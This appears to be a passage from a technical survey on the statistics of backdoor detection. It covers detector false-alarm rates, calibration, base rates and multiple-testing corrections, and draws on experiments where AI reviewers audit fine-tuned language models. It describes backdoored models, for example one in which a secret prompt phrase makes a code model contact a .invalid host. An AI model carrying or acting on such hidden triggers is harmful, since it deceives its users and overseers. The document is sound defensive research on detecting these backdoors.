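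The bound assumes a detector that sees the training set itself and knows both distributions exactly, which is far more than a real detector would have. Even then, J cannot exceed the total variation distance between clean and poisoned training sets. That distance is at most γN times the distance between a single clean example and a single poisoned one. If an attacker replaces ten examples on average (γN = 10) and the single-example distance is 0.01, J is at most 0.1.

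The main theorem concerns a detector that is given the training set and the clean distribution, but not the attacker's distribution. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does essentially no better than guessing. The result also applies to a detector that is given only the trained model, because that detector has less information.

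The proof uses clean data spread evenly over a huge number of possible examples. The attacker secretly picks a random list of these examples and draws the poisoned data from it. Unless the same entry appears twice, the poisoned training set looks just like a clean one to anyone without the list. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only when N approaches the square root of the list's length.

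When the number of possible examples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. For an average error of 10%, and attacks whose distribution may overlap the clean one by up to 0.1%, the minimum is about 10 examples for the small Iris flower dataset, 100,000 for a table of heart disease records, and a number with more than 3,600 digits for CIFAR-10 images.

The theorem rules out a universal detector, meaning one with a guaranteed error rate for any clean data and any attack. It does not rule out detectors for particular attacks, some of which Pichler and colleagues acknowledge work. They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data. Their definition of an attack does not require the poisoned examples to change the model's behaviour, so some of the attacks it covers may be harmless. However, they construct a simple example in which the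 attack moves a classifier's decision boundary and a detector using a known test misses it, with a p-value of 0.24.

The mystery-shopping audit makes the kind of assumptions the theorem requires. The authority chooses the data and the training recipe, and the backdoored half of its pool is a guess about the attack. The trigger images also come from outside the task. If poisoned examples never resemble clean ones, the theorem sets no minimum, because someone who knows the clean distribution and sees the training set could recognise a single poisoned example. But the authority sees only the finished model, so it still has to test how well the clean and backdoored models separate.

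## A limit on false alarms set in advance and tested on 320 clean models

A detector's error rates are more convincing if the tester fixes the cutoff, and the number of false alarms that would count as failure, before making the test models. Bulut (2026) did this in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* for a language model that reviews other models. The language model flagged 7 of 320 clean models. A simple script whose cutoff had produced no false alarms during development flagged 26 of the same 320.

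### Reviewing a fine-tune from one page

In this experiment, a team trusts a small code-writing model and receives a fine-tuned version of it. The team also has a brief, a few sentences describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. In the main backdoor, a secret phrase in the prompt makes the model write code that contacts a host ending in .invalid instead of .test. All the models are fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M (270 million parameters).

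A script compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, without running any text through the model, and produces an 80-row list of the tokens that the change affects most. In the list for one backdoored model, most rows are noise, but one shows that fine-tuning makes "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test". This happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, reads this page, the brief and six example tasks, then outputs a probability from 0 to 100 that the model does something security-relevant that the brief does not cover. A score above 50 flags the model. The cutoff is 50 because a higher score means "more likely than not", so it does not guarantee any particular false detection rate.

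Bulut designed the page on a development set with known backdoors and wrote the prompt before seeing any reply. The test models were created after the page, prompt, cutoff and pass marks were final, with new random seeds and new trigger phrases.

### Why the limit was nine

To pass, the reviewer had to flag at least 75% of the models with the main backdoor and at most 9 of 320 clean ones. Nine is the largest number that keeps the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the false detection rate below 5%. If that rate were actually 5%, 320 clean models would produce 16 false alarms on average. Nine or fewer would occur 4.0% of the time, and ten or fewer 7.2%.

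A smaller test can establish the same bound, but a good detector will often fail it. The table gives the number of clean models needed for each number of false alarms allowed. The last column gives the chance that a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 2% passes the 5% test.

| False alarms allowed | Clean models for a bound below 5% | Clean models for a bound below 1% | Chance of passing the 5% test |
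|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 63% |
| 9 | 311 | 1,568 | 90% |

Even with 320 clean models, a slightly worse detector, with a true false-alarm rate of 3%, would fail the test about half the time.

These calculations assume that the models are independent. Bulut therefore gave each of the 320 its own random seed, training tasks and phrases, and left out 80 other clean models that shared 16 seeds with the backdoored ones. If all 320 had come from 16 seeds, and models with the same seed always got the same verdict, they would have counted as only 16 models, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would have been 17% even with no false alarms.

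Reviewing the same model repeatedly does not replace reviewing new ones either. When Bulut submitted 31 pages a second time, each got the same verdict as before. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used repeated audits to measure false alarms. Their agent inspects the training data and the model and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran it 20 times on each of five harmless and eight harmful fine-tunes, and report a detection rate of 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%.

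A 1% false-alarm rate in 100 audits of harmless models is one false alarm. A cutoff that allowed none would have lowered the detection rate to 6.2%, so the headline result depends on accepting that one. Five models are also weak evidence about other harmless fine-tunes.

### Results at the cutoff of 50

The reviewer passed. It flagged 40 of 47 models with the main backdoor (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. The three groups of clean models gave these results:

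| Clean models | Flagged | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 of 320 (2.2%) | 4.1% |
| Some training tasks ask for a .invalid host | 2 of 320 (0.6%) | 2.0% |
| Training tasks with a certain phrase ask for a .invalid host | 3 of 320 (0.9%) | 2.4% |

The second and third groups test whether the reviewer raises an alarm merely because a model has seen the suspicious word "invalid" in training. They were a weak test, because only 2 of the 736 pages for models of these two kinds listed any form of the word.

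The bounds apply to clean models made with the same training recipe as the clean fine-tunes used for comparison. All the test models came from one generator of web-request tasks and had the same training settings as those fine-tunes. Bulut did not test models from a supplier with a different recipe, such as one with the changed learning rate that caused false alarms in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

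Detection also depended on the kind of model and backdoor. The reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters change only the attention weights, while half of each page describes a part of the network they leave unchanged. The word "invalid" was missing from 41 of the 48 pages, so the reviewer would have had little evidence even with a lower cutoff. When the same reviewer instead read a page comparing the two models' outputs on the six example tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of 48 clean ones.

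Among full fine-tunes, the reviewer caught 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to .localhost, a destination not used in designing the page. It caught 6 of 15 that added a request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name.

### Cutoffs other than 50

Choosing 50 as the cutoff did not affect the main results. None of the 47 backdoored and 960 clean models scored between 21 and 59, so every cutoff from 20 to 59 flags the same models.

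| Models | Number | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, flagged | 40 | 68–96 |
| Backdoored, missed | 7 | 2–20 |
| Clean, flagged | 12 | 60–90 |
| Clean, passed | 948 | 20 or less |

A cutoff of 67 would still catch all 40 backdoored models and might remove a few of the 12 false alarms. Removing all of them would take a cutoff of 90, well inside the range of the backdoored models' scores. Among the lower scores, the missed models are mixed in with the clean ones, 855 of which scored exactly 2, 3 or 5.

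Six of the seven missed pages listed the word "invalid", often in only one or two rows. The reviewer gave these models low scores instead of intermediate ones, so its probability worked much like a yes-or-no answer. Intermediate scores were common only for the backdoor that added a request, where 7 of 15 models scored between 21 and 59, so the result for that backdoor depends on the cutoff.

### Scripts tuned to make no mistakes

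Bulut also wrote four scripts that score the same page. The host-word rule checks for a new word at a position where the example answers have part of a host name or path. The largest-score rule uses the page's measure of how far the most unusual row departs from clean fine-tunes. The trained ranker is a statistical model fitted to the features of each row. The fourth script combines the scores from the first two.

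Each script's cutoff was the lowest that flagged no clean model in the development set. The last column shows how many backdoored models each method would have caught with a cutoff that allowed at most seven false alarms, the same number the reviewer raised.

| Method | Backdoored models caught, of 47 | Clean models flagged, of 320 | Caught with at most 7 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model reviewer | 40 | 7 | 40 |
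| Host-word rule | 40 | 26 | 36 |
| Trained ranker | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Combined script | 33 | 1 | 37 |
| Largest-score rule | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The host-word rule raised no false alarms in development, but its false alarm rate on the test set was 8.1%, with an upper bound of about 11%. It also flagged 18 models in one control group and 17 in the other, so it would have missed the pass mark in all three groups.

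The same tuning method made other cutoffs too strict. The trained ranker caught only 15 backdoored models, although a lower cutoff would have matched the reviewer. The largest-score rule had a cutoff of 14.2, set by the highest-scoring clean model in development. It caught no backdoored test models because none scored above 12.6.

Tuning to zero errors puts the cutoff at the highest clean score, so the cutoff depends on which clean models happen to be in the development set, as it did for the fine-tuned language models described earlier. Even with 35 clean development models exchangeable with the test models, about one development set in twenty would produce a cutoff with an actual false-alarm rate above 8%.

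Chance may not be the only cause. Bulut developed the page in an easier setting, with models fine-tuned on all twelve types of task, while the main test models were fine-tuned on only six. The host-word rule also did best of several scripts on the development set, and picking the best one favours a script that was lucky there.

The scores shifted again in a small experiment with a one-billion-parameter model. The host-word rule, with its old cutoff, flagged 17 of 27 clean models. The largest-score rule, with its cutoff of 14.2, separated all nine backdoored models from the clean ones, because the backdoored models scored 15.2 to 27.7 and the clean ones 4.7 to 12.2. The reviewer, still using a cutoff of 50, also made no mistakes, but zero false alarms on 27 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 10.5%.

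The reviewer's advantage over the scripts therefore comes mostly from having a usable cutoff from the start. It did not clearly rank the models better, since the trained ranker caught just as many at the same false alarm rate. In Bulut's main comparison, which also varied the brief, the reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on cases it should flag and cases it should pass) was 92.8%, against 88.8% for the host-word rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

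### What 13 or 15 clean models leave open

Most tests of language-model detectors use far fewer clean models. In a pilot study by Bulut, a language model flagged none of 21 clean models, which puts the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at 13%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner flagged none of 13 clean models and 36 of 41 poisoned ones. The upper bound on the scanner's false-alarm rate is 21%.

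*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector for pre-trained language models on 15 clean models. The detector flagged none, which puts an upper bound of 18% on its false alarm rate. Most of the 15 were different sizes of the same design, such as BERT, so they may provide less evidence than 15 unrelated models. The detector missed only 1 of 436 backdoored models. If those models were independent, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 1.1%, so the test measured misses far more precisely than false alarms.

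Patronus searches for words that could be triggers and then checks each candidate with two fixed cutoffs. It inserts the word into ordinary texts and compares the model's internal representations, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. A word counts as a trigger if both conditions hold:

- The representation of a text with the word has a similarity below 0.4 to that of the same text without it.
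- Different texts containing the word have a similarity above 0.9 to each other.

Zhao and colleagues varied both cutoffs on a mixture of real triggers and normal words. Accuracy stayed above 97% when the first cutoff was between 0.3 and 0.5 and the second between 0.85 and 0.95. At the chosen values, accuracy was 98.7%, and it was 95.3% on the larger model GPT-Neo with the same cutoffs.

These are error rates per word, but a screen checks several words per model. The search proposes eight candidates per round by default. If each normal word had a 1.3% chance of passing as a trigger, and the candidates were independent, about 10% of clean models would raise a false alarm after one round and 41% after five. The actual chance could be lower or higher, because the 98.7% accuracy does not show how the errors divide between normal words and triggers. Random normal words also do not represent the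 candidates, because the search picks the most suspicious words it can find.

Scores from one clean BERT model are more reassuring. For 16 candidates, the first similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 and the second between 0.67 and 0.74, so none came close to meeting either condition. In a backdoored BERT model, the real triggers had first similarities below 0.18 and second similarities above 0.999. Moderate changes to the cutoffs would not change the verdict on either model, but Zhao and colleagues do not report these scores for the other 14 clean models.

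### Withheld verdicts on 103 public models

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) used much more varied clean models than Bulut did. They collected 103 public checkpoints (saved sets of model weights), including pre-trained, instruction-tuned and distilled models. They also made 114 backdoored checkpoints by editing a few neurons in three base models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited every checkpoint once, with two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

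| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

If a missing decision counts as a pass, the false detection rate is 1.0% for Astra (upper bound 4.5%) and 1.9% for Opus (upper bound 6.0%). On that basis, Astra is the better detector, because it detected 73% of the edited checkpoints and Opus detected 56%.

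A cautious user might instead refuse any model that the auditor has not cleared. With Opus as the auditor, this user would refuse 7 of the 103 unedited checkpoints (6.8%) and 59% of the edited ones. With Astra, the user would refuse every checkpoint, because Astra never judged one clean. Excluding checkpoints without a verdict does not help either. Astra's only verdict on an unedited checkpoint was wrong, so its false detection rate would be 100%, while Opus would have 2 errors in 98.

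Astra's 1% therefore applies to a policy of deploying a model unless the auditor finds tampering. A different prompt that forced a verdict could turn some of the 102 undecided cases into false alarms, but the experiment does not show how many. All these rates also depend on the assumption that nobody had tampered with the public checkpoints before Zeng and colleagues collected them.

The same problem can go unnoticed with a numerical score. When Bulut ran 20 reviews without a page, the reviewer scored each one exactly 50. A rule that flags scores above 50 passes all 20, while a rule that flags scores of 50 or more would flag them all.

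## False alarms when a thousand models are screened

When backdoors are rare, most of the models that a screen flags are clean, even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose that the operator of a model hub screens 1,000 ten-class image classifiers and that 10 of them have a backdoor. This rate of 1% is an assumption for the example, not a measurement. MM-BD flagged 11.3% of clean and 91.3% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models at θ = 0.05. At those rates:

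- The screen flags 990 × 0.113 = 112 clean models.
- It flags 10 × 0.913 = 9 backdoored models.
- The share of flags that are right is 9.13 / (111.87 + 9.13) = 7.5%.

A flag therefore raises the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to 7.5%, and a pass lowers it to 0.1%.

### How the share of correct flags depends on the backdoor rate

If π is the share of models with a backdoor, the share of flags that are right, also called precision, is

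π × true positive rate / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false detection rate)

The table applies this formula to MM-BD's measured rates. The last row instead assumes a false detection rate of 5% at θ = 0.05.

| θ | Clean models flagged, of 990 | Backdoored models flagged, of 10 | Flags that are right | Same, if 10% of models have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 112 | 9.1 | 7.5% | 47% |
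| 0.02 | 112 | 8.8 | 7.3% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 66 | 8.5 | 11% | 59% |
| 0.05, if the nominal rate held | 50 | 9.1 | 16% | 67% |

The backdoor rate matters more here than the cutoff. If 1% of the models had a backdoor, even a perfectly calibrated test with a cutoff of 0.05 would flag five clean models for every backdoored one.

At θ = 0.005, MM-BD flagged no clean models. If its true false-alarm rate were zero, every flag would be correct, but if the rate were at its upper bound of 9.5%, the screen would flag 94 clean models and only 8% of its flags would be correct. The figures for θ = 0.05 are also uncertain. Four false alarms in 30 models give a two-sided 95% interval of 3.8% to 31%, so the screen could flag from 37 to 304 clean models, with the share of correct flags falling from 20% to 3% over that range.

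For at least half of the flagged models to have backdoors, the false detection rate would have to be 0.92% or lower. Establishing this with 95% confidence would require testing 324 clean models with no false alarms.

Benchmarks understate the false alarm problem because they contain a far higher share of backdoored models than a hub is likely to. If half the models had a backdoor, as in TrojAI, 89% of MM-BD's flags at a threshold of 0.05 would be correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision is misleading when the test data contain too many of the rare cases, and recommends relating false positives to the base rate to show how much work they cause.

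Stefan Axelsson described the same difficulty for intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that its detector of malicious commands raised far more false alarms on live data than expected, and that the base rate was the cause.

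### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

If a test flags 5% of clean models and the models are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm first exceeds 50% at 14 clean models. At MM-BD's measured rate of 11.3%, it does so at six.

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm. To keep this chance at or below α across m models, it flags only models with p-values of at most α/m. This works however the p-values depend on each other, as it does for the classes of a single model. For 1,000 models and α = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.00005.

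The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected share of flagged models that are clean, counted as zero when the screen flags nothing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the false discovery rate to tolerate, q.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with the limit qk/m.
4. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and flag the k models with the smallest p-values.

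Suppose that ten models have the p-values below, and that α and q are both 0.05.

| Rank k | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Within the limit? | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes | both |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | yes | both |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no | neither |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.030 | no | neither |
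| 7 | 0.22 | 0.035 | no | neither |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.040 | no | neither |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.045 | no | neither |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | no | neither |

Bonferroni applies a limit of 0.005 to every model and flags two. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The third model's p-value is above its own limit, but the model is still flagged because the fourth model's p-value is within its limit. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 would flag five.

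The limit qk/m comes from a simple estimate. Even if all ten models were clean, a cutoff of 0.020 would flag 10 × 0.020 = 0.2 of them on average, which is 5% of the four models the screen flags at that cutoff. The exact guarantee, given by Deng and Fu (2026) in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, is that the false discovery rate is at most q times the share of clean models, provided that the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. The false discovery rate is an average over many screens, so more than 5% of the flags in a particular screen can be wrong.

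A hub operator who sends flagged models to reviewers would usually want Benjamini–Hochberg, because it limits the share of flagged models that are clean. The operator can also tolerate a share far above 5%. If all ten backdoored models had tiny p-values, q = 50% would flag about 20 models at a cutoff near 0.01, and reviewers would find a backdoor in about half of them. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) also uses the procedure to make a shortlist. In a simulated search of 200 regions, ten of which contained a signal, a q of 10% put the cutoff just past those ten.

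Bonferroni suits decisions where a single false alarm is serious. A hub operator might want it before automatically removing models or accusing their publishers, and a buyer of ten models might want it if one flag would end the contract with the supplier.

A buyer who tests only one model has no other tests to correct for, but the base rate still matters. If the buyer can easily choose another model, a false alarm does little harm, so a cutoff that flags more models is better. With 1% of models backdoored, a model that passes MM-BD at 0.05 has a 0.10% chance of being backdoored, compared with 0.18% for one that passes at 0.005.

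### What happens when the p-values are wrong

Both procedures take the p-values as given, so even the very small ones must be accurate. The p-values were inaccurate in the earlier example with exponential class margins, where MM-BD's nominal 5% false detection rate was actually 16.8%. At the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00005, the same calculation gives an actual rate of 0.47%, which is 93 times the nominal rate. The screen would flag 4.6 of the 990 clean models on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99% instead of 5%.

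Benjamini–Hochberg does worse, because each false alarm raises the cutoff for the next model. If all ten backdoored models had tiny p-values, the procedure with q = 5% would end up with a cutoff of about 0.0017. The actual false alarm rate at that cutoff is 2.4%, so the screen would flag about 24 clean models along with the ten backdoored ones. About 71% of its flags would be wrong, instead of the intended 5%.

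MM-BD's designers trained a clean model to have one very large margin, and its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. A Bonferroni correction would flag this model even in a screen of four billion models.

Counting false alarms is an impractical way to check such small p-values. To show with 95% confidence that a cutoff of 0.00005 flags no more than 0.005% of clean models, a tester would need to run about 60,000 clean models without a single false alarm.

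### Why conformal p-values need so many clean models

Conformal p-values do not depend on a fitted curve, but with N calibration models they cannot fall below 1/(N + 1). To reach the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00005, N must be at least 19,999. The small CIFAR-10 models that CBD uses for calibration take 31 seconds each to train, so training that many would take about a week on one graphics card. Its TinyImageNet models take 41 minutes each, which would raise the total to about 19 months.

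Benjamini–Hochberg can manage with fewer, but only if it flags many models at once. As Deng and Fu show, it flags either nothing or at least m/(q(N + 1)) models. For 1,000 models and q = 5%:

| Calibration models | Smallest possible number of flags, other than zero |
|---|---|
| 100 | 199 |
| 1,999 | 10 |
| 19,999 | 1 |

With 100 calibration models, a screen of a hub with ten backdoored models would almost certainly flag nothing, even if all ten scored higher than every clean model. The screen would flag all ten with 1,999 calibration models if each scored higher than all of them, but it might flag none if even one did not.

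The same limit affects other fields. Malekpouri and Lotfi (2026), in *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design*, calculated that approving a single gene-editing guide from a pool of 2,000 at q = 10% also takes 19,999 calibration examples. The public dataset they studied had ten, and the procedure approved nothing in at least 96.7% of their trials.

They also tested an ordinary cutoff tuned on the calibration data. It broke the error limit in 37% to 47% of trials, but it accepted about twice as many guides as the conformal method. When they restricted it to the same number of guides, the two methods had the same error rate, so the guarantee had made the cutoff stricter without making the accepted guides any safer.

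Adding randomness removes the lower limit on p-values, but Bonferroni would still miss nearly every backdoor. A suspect that outscores all 100 calibration models can receive a random p-value between 0 and 1/101 instead of exactly 1/101, but this falls below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 only 0.5% of the time. Deng and Fu prove that this method controls the false discovery rate if the random draws are independent and the clean suspects are exchangeable with the calibration models. They also show that giving the smaller draws to the more suspicious models can make the p-values invalid.

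Conformal p-values from a shared calibration set are dependent, but Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is a positive kind that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows. The procedure therefore controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets, but the rate can exceed its target for a particular set.

Other procedures are less robust. Fisher's combination test, for example, pools all the p-values to test whether a batch contains any backdoored model. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many suspects as calibration models, its nominal 5% error rate rises to 20.5% in large samples. Their formula gives about 31% for 1,000 suspects and 100 calibration models.

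### What a false alarm costs

The time needed to handle flags depends on what the user does with a flagged model. Zeng and colleagues gave their language-model auditors up to two hours per checkpoint. At that rate, auditing the 121 flagged models in the MM-BD example would take up to 242 hours, compared with up to 2,000 hours for all 1,000 models.

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) measured the downside of repairing models that were never backdoored. Their method fits a small adapter to the model for each class. A class that needs only a small adjustment, closely aligned with the existing weights, is a likely backdoor target. The method does this once with clean images and once with images generated from the model, and repairs the model if the two lists of likely targets overlap.

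It started a repair on 12 of 48 clean models:

| Task | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|
| 10 classes | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| 43 or 100 classes | 2 of 24 (8.3%) |

Two short lists are more likely to overlap by chance when they draw from only ten classes. The rate for larger tasks is uncertain, since 2 in 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%.

The 12 unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and 4.7 at most. The repair rejects any version of the model that loses more than five points, which partly explains the maximum. Averaged over all 48 clean models, the loss was about 0.7 points.

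A user could skip detection and repair every model. Arazzi and Nocera tested two other repair methods, which removed backdoors at least as thoroughly as their own, on clean CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy fell by 20 to 31 points on average, so using a detector to choose which models to repair would protect most clean models from serious damage, even if it raised many false alarms. When a repair does little damage, false alarms matter less and the user can choose a cutoff that flags more models.

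### A cheap screen followed by a stricter one

An operator can run a fast detector on every model and a slower, more reliable one on the models it flags. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) proposes a detector that could serve as the first stage. It feeds random noise into the final part of a classifier and compares the responses of the classes, without using data or computing gradients. The first stage's cutoff should err toward flagging models, because the second stage can't catch a backdoored model that the first one passed.

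Suppose MM-BD at 0.05 is the first stage, and the second stage flags 90% of the backdoored models it receives and 5% of the clean ones. The final list would then contain 5.6 clean and 8.2 backdoored models, so 59% of the flags would be right. This assumes that the clean models the first detector flags are no more likely than other clean models to be flagged by the second. If both detectors respond to the same unusual class, the second might flag 30% of the clean models it receives. The final list would then contain 34 clean models, and only 20% of the flags would be right.

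Running MM-BD again at 0.005 on the models it flagged at 0.05 gives almost the same result as running it once at 0.005, so the second stage needs a different kind of evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* suggests a better second step for language models, which is to recover a candidate trigger from the weights and test it. If the model misbehaves only when the trigger is in the prompt, this is direct evidence of a backdoor.

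Testing fewer models in a second stage may still require more calibration models than a single-stage screen. With a Bonferroni correction for 121 models instead of 1,000, conformal p-values would need 2,419 calibration models instead of 19,999. But the first detector flagged every clean model that reaches the second stage, so the calibration models must have failed the first screen too, unless the two detectors' scores are independent among clean models. At a false detection rate of 11.3%, finding 2,419 such models would mean training about 21,400.

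### When the verdict is "suspicious"

Some detectors have a third verdict for unclear cases. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner for language models that inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and searches the outputs for dangerous actions, such as a request to download a file or start a program. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" if it finds such an action, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker signs, such as unusual internal activity, and "clean" if it finds no signs.

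In the first test, the scanner called all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". In a later test of 22 models, the results were:

| Models | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The false detection rate depends on what the user does with a suspicious model, as with the undecided checkpoints in Zeng and colleagues' audits. If the user deploys it, the false detection rate in the later test is 0 of 17, with an upper bound of 16%, but the scanner misses one backdoor in five. If the user holds it back, the rate is 17 of 17, with a lower bound of 84%. Tanveer recommends quarantine and acknowledges a "benign-review burden". Under that policy, the scanner raised a false alarm on every clean model in both tests.

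The label "suspicious" is also misleading here. At the later test's rates, if ten of 1,000 screened models had backdoors, the scanner would label eight of the ten "backdoored" and the other 992 models "suspicious". Only two of those 992, or 0.2%, would have a backdoor, so a "suspicious" model would be less likely to have one than a model picked at random from the 1,000 (1%). The test's rates are probably optimistic as well, because Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on the same models.

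A middle category based on p-values can have the same fault. Suppose an operator treats a model as backdoored if MM-BD's p-value is below 0.005 and sends it for review if the p-value is between 0.005 and 0.05. At the measured rates, the review group would contain 112 clean models and 0.9 backdoored ones. Only 0.8% of the group would have a backdoor, slightly less than in the hub as a whole, so reviewers would do about as well by picking models at random.
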